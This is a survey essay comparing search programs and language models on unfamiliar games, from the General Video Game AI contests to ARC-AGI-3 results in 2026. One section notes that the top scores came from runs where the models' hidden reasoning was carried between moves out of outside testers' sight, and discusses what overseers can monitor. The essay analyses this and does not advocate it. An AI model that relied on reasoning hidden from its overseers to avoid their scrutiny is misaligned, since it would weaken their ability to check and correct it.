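The best programs won about half of their games. Perez-Liebana and Gaina report that YOLOBOT, which had the highest win rate in the contest's history, won between 41.6% and 63.8% of its games, depending on the set of games. It does well in games without chance if the solution is short or of medium length. It also outperformed the other programs in games with chance, where it uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with several additions. For example, if a simulated move loses the game, YOLOBOT goes back one step and tries up to four alternatives before it records a result. Another addition is that it ignores any action that has the same effect as doing nothing.

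Simpler methods did much worse. Perez-Liebana and Gaina ran 14 of them on 100 public games, playing each game's five levels 20 times, for a total of 10,000 plays per method. Each method had a budget of 900 simulator steps per move. Three were versions of MCTS, eight used rolling-horizon evolution, and three used random search, which is the same method without the evolution.

A version of rolling-horizon evolution had the highest win rate, 26.0%. Random search with sequences of ten actions came third with 24.3%, just ahead of the best MCTS version. The standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so this experiment cannot show which of the leading programs is best. Lengthening the random sequences to 90 actions made a larger difference, reducing random search's win rate to 16.3%, the lowest in the experiment. Few sequences that long would have fitted into the budget, and most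 of each one would have been irrelevant to the next move.

YOLOBOT's results come from different sets of games than the other programs' results, so the difference in win rates is only a rough measure of its advantage. Results depend heavily on the choice of games and rivals. For example, the sample MCTS program came third of 18 in the first contest, with a win rate of about 32%, but 31st in a contest in late 2015, with a win rate of 12%.

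### More computing time

One explanation for these low win rates is that 40 milliseconds is too short. Nelson's *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* tested this by running the sample MCTS program on all 62 games that were public in April 2016. Nelson limited the number of simulations instead of the time, so other researchers could repeat the experiment on any computer. The contest's 40 milliseconds allowed about 30 simulations per move on average. Nelson started with one simulation per move and doubled up to 1,024, more than 30 times the contest's budget. He ran each game 50 times at the lower settings and 25 times from 128 simulations upwards.

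The program won about 22% of the time at the contest's budget and about 26% with 256 simulations, but did no better with 1,024. In more than half of the games it rarely won at any budget, and in a few it won most of the time even with very little search. Only about a dozen games clearly separated small budgets from large ones. In one of them, *Intersection*, the program won every play with four simulations per move.

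Extra search changed how the program lost. With a small budget, it often died, for example by running into an enemy. With the largest budgets, it avoided such defeats in 78% of plays, but most plays then ended at the 1,000-step limit, which counts as a loss in most of these games. Surviving that long takes some skill in Pac-Man, but in Sokoban a player can make the level unsolvable and then wait safely until time runs out.

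Nelson's result does not rule out that other search programs could benefit from more time. The sample program stops each simulation after ten moves, so it misses a goal 20 moves away whether it runs 30 simulations or a thousand. Nelson also suggests that the program may misjudge games of chance because its tree stores particular positions. The experiment shows that this design needed more than extra time. Soemers's improvements to the same program gained 17 percentage points, compared with four in Nelson's experiment, although the two researchers used slightly different collections of games.

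### Taking the simulator away

In the learning track, the organisers removed the simulator, so agents had to learn by playing the real game. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more reward.

In 2017, agents had five minutes to practise each game before they played its hidden levels. Liu reports in *Learning in GVGAI* that a simple version of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, won with 184 points. An agent that moved at random came second with 178. An entry with the same name as the planning champion, YOLOBOT, came last of six with 112.

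Results on the practice levels poorly predicted results on the hidden levels. The Q-learning agent had come last in practice, and the agent that had come first fell to fifth on the hidden levels. The agents could request the positions of all objects as text, so failure to read the screen does not fully explain their poor results.

Liu also compares the best learning agent on each hidden game with the best planning agent. One of the ten games had bugs. On each of the other nine, the best planner scored higher, usually by a large margin. In one game the best planner averaged 216 points and no learner averaged more than 1. The margin was small in another, where the best planner scored about 31,700 and the best learner about 29,400. In two of the nine games, the best score in the learning track came from the agent that moved at random.

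In 2018, the organisers published the three games in advance, and entrants had a month to train their agents on two levels of each, using any computer they liked. The organisers kept three other levels of each game hidden. The first game was a version of Aliens in which the player can move and shoot in four directions. The second was a puzzle about switching on lights, and the third was a version of a game designed to mislead agents that chase immediate rewards.

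One group at the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences submitted the only two entries. The organisers added a random agent and three neural-network agents that they had trained themselves (DQN, a variant of DQN, and A2C). They also ran OLETS, which had access to the simulator. The table gives average scores on hidden levels 3, 4 and 5 of each game. A dash means that the organisers did not run the agent because the screen size changed between levels.

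| Game and level | Sarsa entry (first) | Q-learning entry (second) | Random agent (third) | DQN | DQN variant | A2C | OLETS with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens variant, level 3 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | 61.5 | 36.8 | 8.1 | 41.7 |
| Aliens variant, level 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 48.6 |
| Aliens variant, level 5 | −1 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −2 | −2 | 3.1 |
| Lights puzzle, level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
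| Lights puzzle, level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lights puzzle, level 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Misleading rewards, level 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | – | – | – | 4.2 |
| Misleading rewards, level 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | – | – | – | 8.1 |
| Misleading rewards, level 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | – | – | – | 14 |

The random agent scored higher than the winning entry on four of the nine levels. Learning clearly succeeded only once, when DQN scored 61.5 on level 3 of the Aliens variant and beat OLETS. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that this level closely resembles one of the practice levels. DQN scored about zero on the game's other two levels, which have the same rules. OLETS had a simulator but still solved nothing on two of the three puzzle levels.

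The comparison somewhat overstates the simulator's effect. From 2018, learning agents received only a picture of the screen and the score, whereas OLETS also had a structured list of objects. A network that expects pictures of one size may fail at a game just because the game's picture is a different size. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, blame both raw screenshots and the large differences between practice levels and hidden ones.

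The organisers made the hidden levels easier in later editions, but the entries improved little. In one of the two contests in 2019, the random agent came first on points. The second-placed agent won more plays, 20 of 180 against 9, but did worse in the level-by-level ranking. From 2020, the organisers kept the screen size fixed within each game and made the hidden levels by changing or combining the practice levels. Four of that year's five entries still ranked below the random agent. The other entry came first using a version of Hu and colleagues' own method, but won only 10 of 180 plays. There were no entries in 2021.

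Hu and colleagues then tested their method in more detail on the 2020 games. Their agents see the whole screen and also a close-up of the player's surroundings, which are more likely to look alike across levels. In GoldDigger, a game about collecting jewels and avoiding monsters, adding the close-up usually raised scores on hidden levels. However, one agent that always took its top-rated action averaged 129 points on a practice level and −1 on a copy with an extra wall, where it got stuck in a corner. When the same type of agent chose actions with some randomness, it averaged 106 on the altered level.

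In a maze game with very few rewards, some agents won on the practice levels but failed on the hidden ones, probably because they had learned a path through one map. That game was also hard for planning programs, and only OLETS won it more than rarely. In GoldDigger, though, OLETS won 41 of its 60 plays on the hidden levels without any practice.

### The design that won, and why

Under these rules, the most successful design for single-player video games was a program that searched in a supplied simulator and chose a search method for each game. YOLOBOT and Return42, the two programs that test for chance before choosing a method, together won five of the eight single-player planning contests. This fits the weaknesses of the separate methods, since an exact plan fails when a monster moves unexpectedly and MCTS rarely finds a long solution. However, the wins do not prove that choosing a method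 was decisive, because YOLOBOT also had better ways to value states and discard useless actions, and no program that chose between methods won any of the four two-player contests.

No single search method was best in all games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe many attempts to improve MCTS, most of which helped in some games but had no effect or did harm in others. One version plans in larger units, such as "go to that object", instead of single steps. It beat plain MCTS in games with small levels or few objects and lost to it in larger ones. In games with realistic physics, MCTS did better on average when it chose a new action at every step, but in some of these games it lost every time unless it repeated each action for several steps.

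A program that could recognise which method suits an unseen game would therefore have a large advantage. YOLOBOT does a simple version of this by testing whether a game involves chance. Researchers have also tried to sort games by the objects in them, but Perez-Liebana and Gaina judge that neither the resulting categories nor the available methods worked well enough across many games. After the contest ended, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* that researchers still cannot say well which versions of MCTS suit which games, despite almost two decades of work.

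The contests' rules also gave search a large advantage over learning. A planning agent received a working simulator but only one second to prepare, too little to train a neural network on the new game. The General Game Playing contest allowed more time, but it gave every player the game's complete rules, which were enough to build an exact simulator. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that supplying a simulator favours planning methods. The results therefore show only what works best when an agent can simulate an unfamiliar game correctly from the start and has little time to learn. Such simulation is uncommon outside these contests. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points out that most modern video games cannot provide fast, accurate simulations at scale, and neither can the real world.

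The learning track attracted only 16 entries in five years, and from 2018 it tested programs on unseen levels instead of unseen games. Its results show that the reinforcement learning programs of the time transferred poorly even between levels with the same rules. They are much weaker evidence about what a large, well-funded effort could have achieved without a simulator.

In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson described a harder version of their contest, in which players would have to infer the rules from examples of play instead of being given them. In an even harder version, which they called "really general game playing", a player would receive only its observations, its available actions and a running score. They did not expect anyone to work on that version soon. ARC-AGI-3 is close to it but does not provide a running score.

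## Who learned unseen games when no simulator was supplied?

The learning track of General Video Game AI ended without an agent that could reliably master new levels, even after practice. ARC-AGI-3 provides no practice, rules or simulator. In its 2025 preview, programs that explored the games systematically completed more levels than language models did. By late 2026, language models were completing nearly all the levels, but under rules that penalized exploration far more heavily.

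### How ARC Prize scores a game without rules

A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns that it has done something right only when it advances to the next level. The first level is easy and shows what the controls do, and later levels combine new mechanics with the old ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals.

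The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games. ARC Prize publishes 25 of them as a demonstration, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so a score on one set is weak evidence of how well a system would do on the other.

An agent scores well by learning from few actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, its score for that level is

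$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last contributes a third of the score and the first only a fifteenth.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after it uses five times the human number of actions on a level. A completed level is therefore worth at least 4%, and an agent that would have needed six times the human number gets nothing. This rule has little effect on an agent that understands the game, but it rules out exhaustive search.

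Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco to set the human baseline. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so the 100% human score reported in its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't mean that a typical person would solve every game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

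### The 2025 preview

The preview contest ran for a month in July and August 2025. Teams could practise on three public games and competed to complete the most levels in three hidden ones (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*). The organisers tested eight entries on the hidden games. The table gives results for six of them, taken from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Efficiency score | Actions used |
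|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of states and a small network | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of states | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |

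StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, uses a four-layer network of a type common in image recognition. It tries an action, checks whether the picture changed, and trains the network to predict which actions will change the picture. It then chooses those actions more often, so it wastes fewer moves. In a game called vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which objects respond. The network does not predict what the change will be or whether it will help, so the program still has to find the winning combination by chance.

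Blind Squirrel records each screen it sees and which action led from one to another. It drops actions that change nothing or lead in circles. When it makes progress, it works backwards through its record and labels each screen with its distance from that success. It then trains a small network on these labels to rank actions by how much closer each is likely to bring it to the next success.

The third-placed program involves no learning from examples at all. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

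1. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click. It masks the bar that counts down the remaining moves, because otherwise every screen would look new.
2. It sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour, with the most button-like patches in the top group.
3. In the current state, it picks an untested action from the top group at random, carries it out in the real game and records the state that follows.
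4. If the current state has no such action left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that does.
5. If it can reach no such state, it adds the next group of patches and continues.

If the screen contains 30 patches, the program has 30 clicks to test instead of one for each of the 4,096 cells. In the maze from the first section, which has ten open squares besides the exit, it would have to test 40 combinations of square and key, and also walk between the squares. Real levels can have far too many states for this. The program got stuck at the third level of one public game and the sixth level of another.

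*ARC-AGI-3* calls the top two entries "informed search", but neither works like the planners in the video game contests. StochasticGoose doesn't simulate future states. The graph explorer builds a limited forward model by recording the state that follows each action it tries, and it searches this record for the shortest route. It still has to test each untried action in the game itself, because the record doesn't cover those actions. The preview is therefore better evidence for systematic exploration than for looking ahead.

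The exploring programs could also take far more actions. Each run could last eight hours at ten actions per second, which allowed 96,000 actions in each of the three games. Fluxonian had to wait for its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, before each action and took only about 4,000 per game. To make the comparison fairer, Rudakov and colleagues also limited their own program to 4,000. It completed ten levels of the hidden games in a typical run, compared with five for Fluxonian and six for an agent that moved at random. Exploration therefore did better even without the extra actions, although the Fluxonian figure comes from a single run.

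The ranking also depends on the metric. Fluxonian completed less than half as many levels as the graph explorer, but its efficiency score was more than twice as high because it used far fewer actions on the levels it solved. If the contest had ranked entries by efficiency, Fluxonian would have come second.

A programming error kept the graph explorer from completing several levels. The program did not mark an action as tested if it restarted the level, so it sometimes kept repeating the same action. In later runs without the error, the program completed a median of 16 hidden levels instead of 12, which would still have left it behind StochasticGoose.

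ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by brute force, and it designed the full benchmark to prevent this. Its test programs made up to a million random moves in a game to check that no level after the first could be solved by luck. The limit of five times the human number of actions also hinders brute force. People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33, so under this limit StochasticGoose would have had to stop after fewer than 25 of its 350 useless clicks.

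### From under 1% to 100%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March 2026, the highest of the language models tested at the launch. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize, with the dates on its results page.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
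| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Most other models remained far behind. That same autumn, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.81%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two early models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a bucket and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the bucket and then pour. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 played a game about matching keys as if it were Breakout.

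A model could complete a level with the wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects of the right shape, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Part of the later improvement came from the harness. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6's poor score, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as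 much text.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepted such settings as fair because every customer can use them and OpenAI had not developed them for this benchmark. He still objected to harnesses built specifically for the games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had found that such harnesses could help very unevenly. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

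In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a specialised harness to score about 99% on the public games (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The harness had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result, so the 99% partly reflects second attempts.

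Training may also explain some of the improvement. The hidden games were new to the models, but their format had been public since 2025, so developers could have trained models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test of this idea on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

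Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be a coincidence, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. The two positions are compatible, because a model can become better at reasoning in general and also benefit from practice with the genre. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these scores how much each contributed.

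### Astra with and without its hidden reasoning

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, which the testers can read. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to summarise long conversations. ARC Prize reports these scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings.

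| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best result was 62.7% with only its visible notes and 99.9% with its hidden reasoning preserved. More reasoning effort usually helped with notes alone, but made almost no difference with preserved reasoning. The best run with preserved reasoning cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. However, the two harnesses also differ in their summaries, so the gap does not measure the value of hidden reasoning alone.

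ARC Prize's testers can't read the preserved reasoning, but OpenAI may be able to. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 reasons in private messages before it replies, and that a developer can keep those messages in use by sending the identifier of the previous response, without having to handle the reasoning itself. If Astra's adapter works the same way, OpenAI holds the reasoning and may be able to read it, so what an overseer can monitor may depend on whether the overseer works for the provider.

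Other models show a similar gap. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra dropped from 100% to 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 81.2%. The near-perfect scores therefore come from runs where outsiders could not read everything the model carried from one move to the next.

The scores do show that Astra learned quickly. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This rules out the kind of brute force that succeeded in the preview. But the thinking between actions was expensive. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

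### Smaller models on Kaggle

ARC Prize also ran a competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, in which entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access. It awarded an interim prize for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. According to ARC Prize, all three winners used small language models rather than graph explorers.

The winner was The Duck, from Tufa Labs, which had also won the preview with StochasticGoose. The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables. A model with 27 billion parameters then writes and runs code to examine the board, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It deletes its oldest messages to avoid running out of context. The team found that the model played worse with tools they had designed by hand than with tools it improvised itself.

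The runners-up, Reki and forge, show a 31-billion-parameter model pictures of the board and ask it for the next action. Reki borrows from the explorers of 2025. Its fallback clicks favour small, rare-coloured patches that look like buttons, and it stops clicking on a type of object that never responds. Forge can also generate several candidate actions and score them, but its best run had this switched off.

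Tufa Labs also won the final ranking, announced on 4 December, with 72.56%. Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The system Frieder describes scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor, using an open model with 176 billion parameters that Frieder compressed to fit. It did not train on the test games or use a learned rule for exploring. A strong score therefore did not require Astra's budget, although Astra and the Kaggle entries played different hidden games.

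### Language models on the older arcade games

In another test, *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with search programs on General Video Game AI games. A program translates each game's rules into English and draws the current screen with text characters. The language model receives both, along with a list of possible actions, and chooses an action. It has no simulator and, in the main experiment, no memory of earlier moves. The search programs have a simulator but no written rules.

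Li and colleagues ran nine language models on five levels of each of six games, five times per level. The table gives the percentage of plays won by the three best language models and four other programs. PPO is a reinforcement learning method. The last column gives the simple mean over the six games.

| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Human-designed Sokoban | Generated Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
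|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
| Sample MCTS | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Rolling-horizon evolution | 100 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 36 | 31 |
| PPO | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the search programs were strongest overall, but Gemini 3 Flash had the same average as OLETS, which won the 2014 contest. The two did well in different games. OLETS won more than half its plays of Boulderdash, where falling rocks and fast enemies make any careless step dangerous, while all nine language models lost every time. The best language models did better at Sokoban, which is hard for search because its solutions are long and exact.

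With only 25 plays per game, differences of ten or twenty percentage points may be due to chance. The games have been public for years, so the language models' training data may include them, or at least Sokoban and Zelda. Giving the models a history of up to 20,000 tokens did not significantly improve their results. The models that later scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 were not among the nine tested here, so the scores of zero on Boulderdash may be out of date.

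### Search against language models

Language models that could keep their earlier work have the best record on games without a simulator, but search may not have had a fair chance against them. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Rudakov and colleagues' experiment with 4,000 actions per game, search beat a language model from 2025. The published results include no run of StochasticGoose or the graph explorer on the full benchmark, where the harder games and the limit on actions would probably have stopped both early. Limiting actions makes sense when mistakes can do serious damage, as with a robot or a live computer system, but not when testing software that can restart a program thousands of times without risk.

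Each side had an advantage in some resources. The explorers in the preview could take more than 20 times as many actions as Fluxonian. Astra had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each run and had been trained on an enormous amount of text and code before its first game. The graph explorer's only prior knowledge was its programmers' ideas about what a button looks like.

The two tests suggest that the language models' main advantage was in learning how a game works. OLETS could match a capable language model when it had a simulator, but the explorers of 2025 had no simulator and had to learn each effect by trying it. Astra could apparently infer a general rule from a few observations and then predict the results of actions it had never taken. An agent that can do this has its own forward model, which it can search.

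ARC-AGI-3's games also make such a model unusually easy to get right. In the released preview games, the same action in the same state always had the same result. The graph explorer depends on this consistency, and Rudakov and colleagues expect the method to fail in games with chance or hidden information. Consistency also helps language models, because one observation is enough to refute a wrong rule. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

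## Can search and language models still be told apart?

A language model that has worked out a game's rules can write them as a program and run a search in it. GPT-6 Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3 when it had a sandbox to run code in. Such an agent is both a search program and a language model, so classifying it as one or the other does not help an overseer. It is more useful to ask where the search takes place, and which parts of the agent are readable code and which are learned numbers. On that basis there are five arrangements.

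| Arrangement | Example | Readable code | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written search with hand-written values | Deep Blue, OLETS | Search, forward model and evaluation function | None |
| Search with a learned evaluation | AlphaZero | Search and rules of the game | Values of positions and suggested moves |
| Search in a learned model | MuZero | Search | Simulated states, rewards, values and suggested moves |
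| Search code or a simulator written by a language model | GPT-6 Astra with a sandbox | The program that the model wrote | The language model that wrote it |
| Search-like computation inside a network | DRC | Only the code that runs the network | Everything that determines the move |

### From hand-written values to learned models

The oldest design combines a search function with an evaluation function. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997. OLETS and the other winners of the video game contests work similarly. If such a program gives a position a strange value, a programmer can find the line of code responsible.

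AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, keeps the tree search but gets its values from a neural network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same design in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. For each position, the network predicts the result of the game and gives every legal move a probability, called its prior. The search then favours moves with a high prior. In a common form of the rule, known as PUCT, it selects the action with the highest value of

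$$\bar{Q} + cP\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $P$ is the prior, and the other symbols mean the same as in the UCT formula. Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and the network assigns priors of 60%, 30% and 10% to actions A, B and C from the earlier UCT example. Their scores are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.54, so the search examines A again, whereas UCT would have examined C. An overseer can check this arithmetic but can't learn from the code why C has a prior of only 10%.

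The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. Training shifts the network's priors towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and its predicted result towards the actual one. The search therefore improves the network, which then guides later searches. AlphaZero simulates moves with the real rules of the game, which its programmers supply as code.

MuZero has to learn the simulator as well. Rodionov (2026) points out in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that MuZero learns to predict only what planning requires (rewards, values and likely moves) and does not reconstruct the full picture of the game. Its search tree has visit counts and averages like AlphaZero's, but each simulated state is a list of learned numbers instead of a board position. How much of that list a person can decode is a separate problem.

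### Simulating a game in text

A language model can also simulate a game by reasoning about it in text. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) measured how accurately four models do this. They gave the models the formal rules of 35 games from the General Game Playing collections and compared their answers with those of a program that applies the rules exactly. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely right.

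| Model | Give the next state | List all legal moves | Give the state after five stated moves | Choose five legal moves and give the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 71.1 | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, about 80% of its five-step answers would be right. The actual figure was 73.4%. Some errors were only in the format. In a game called Battlebrushes, for example, the model repeatedly found the right facts but misplaced the brackets.

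Other errors would matter more to an overseer. The written rules of a trading game called Farmers leave out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys a different type. Common sense suggests that the old goods disappear, and the models simulated the game as if this were in the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes, but not while it was simulating the game. A future simulated in text may therefore follow common-sense rules instead of the rules the model was given.

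Familiar words also affected the results. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the rules with unrelated dictionary words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five-step score fell from 73.4% to 52.3%. With random strings of letters and digits, it fell only to 64.3%, perhaps because they have no everyday meaning to interfere with the rules. Google has since released several newer models, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

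### Writing the simulator as a program

A program applies its rules the same way at every step, so it avoids slips of this kind, although a wrong rule stays wrong until someone corrects it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write such programs. For each game, the model received the rules in ordinary language and records of five plays of that game. It then wrote a Python simulator with separate functions for legal moves, the next state, chance events such as dice rolls, what each player can see, and rewards.

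The researchers' software turns every step of the recorded games into a set of tests. A simulator fails if it crashes or predicts the wrong state, observation, reward or legal moves. The software sends the error message back to the language model, which rewrites the code. It keeps many versions so it can return to an earlier one if a rewrite makes things worse, and it tends to pick one that passes most tests or has had few repairs.

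Card games need one more function because a player cannot see the other players' hands. The language model writes code that guesses a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The software replays this history in the simulator and checks whether the player would have seen exactly what they saw in the real game. A history that passes this check is possible but not necessarily likely.

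Once the simulator is finished, the language model plays no further part. Before each move, a standard Monte Carlo tree search, or a variant for games with hidden information, runs 1,000 simulations in the simulator. In some games the search also uses an evaluation function that the language model wrote. The researchers had no correct answer to test such a function against, so they generated several and chose the best by tournament.

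The ten test games included backgammon, Connect Four and gin rummy, as well as four that the researchers invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. Each pairing played 100 matches. In all five games without hidden information, the search program beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and it played about as well as the same search running on the real game code. In the five games with hidden information, it beat or equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro in four and lost in Hand of War, one of the invented games. Both sides used the same language model, so the advantage came from having it write code for a search instead of choosing moves itself.

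Gin rummy has complicated scoring, and 500 calls to the language model did not produce a correct simulator. Lehrach and colleagues give two figures for the simulator's accuracy on new positions, 75% and 79%. The program still won, but they attribute this to a weak opponent.

Code that passed every test could also be inaccurate in new situations. In one experiment, the researchers never revealed the hidden information, even in the recorded games. The guessing function for a bargaining game passed all its tests on those records but only 67% of the tests on new games. An overseer who knew only the first result would have overestimated the function's accuracy.

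### Writing the search itself

In September 2026, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in which Gemini 3.5 Flash edits the search code. The system compiles each new version, has it play games, and builds further versions from the successful ones. The C++ code has two parts. One is the tree search, which has to work in every game. The other contains knowledge about a single game, such as values and priors, and the language model writes this part from the game's rules.

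Good knowledge of a game could make a mediocre search look strong. To separate their effects, the system compares each new search with a standard PUCT search that uses the same knowledge. It also automatically checks that the code that guesses hidden information does not look at the opponent's cards.

The researchers ran the whole process five times on 50 training games. They then tested the resulting searches in more than 400 environments against 15 established versions of MCTS, with 50 milliseconds per move. The test games included 19 existing games not used in training and 360 generated by software. On the 19 existing games, the new searches ranked above PUCT in 62% of games on average and above plain UCT in 60%. On the generated games, the figures were 70% and 59%.

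The advantage over PUCT almost disappeared when trained neural networks supplied the values and priors. In 17 such games, the new searches ranked higher in 53%, too close to half to count as an improvement. Programs built for a single game were much stronger than the new searches. Even against these programs' easiest settings, the new searches scored meaningfully only in Othello, with between 32% and 41%. Li and colleagues conclude that a better search can improve on the knowledge it receives but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

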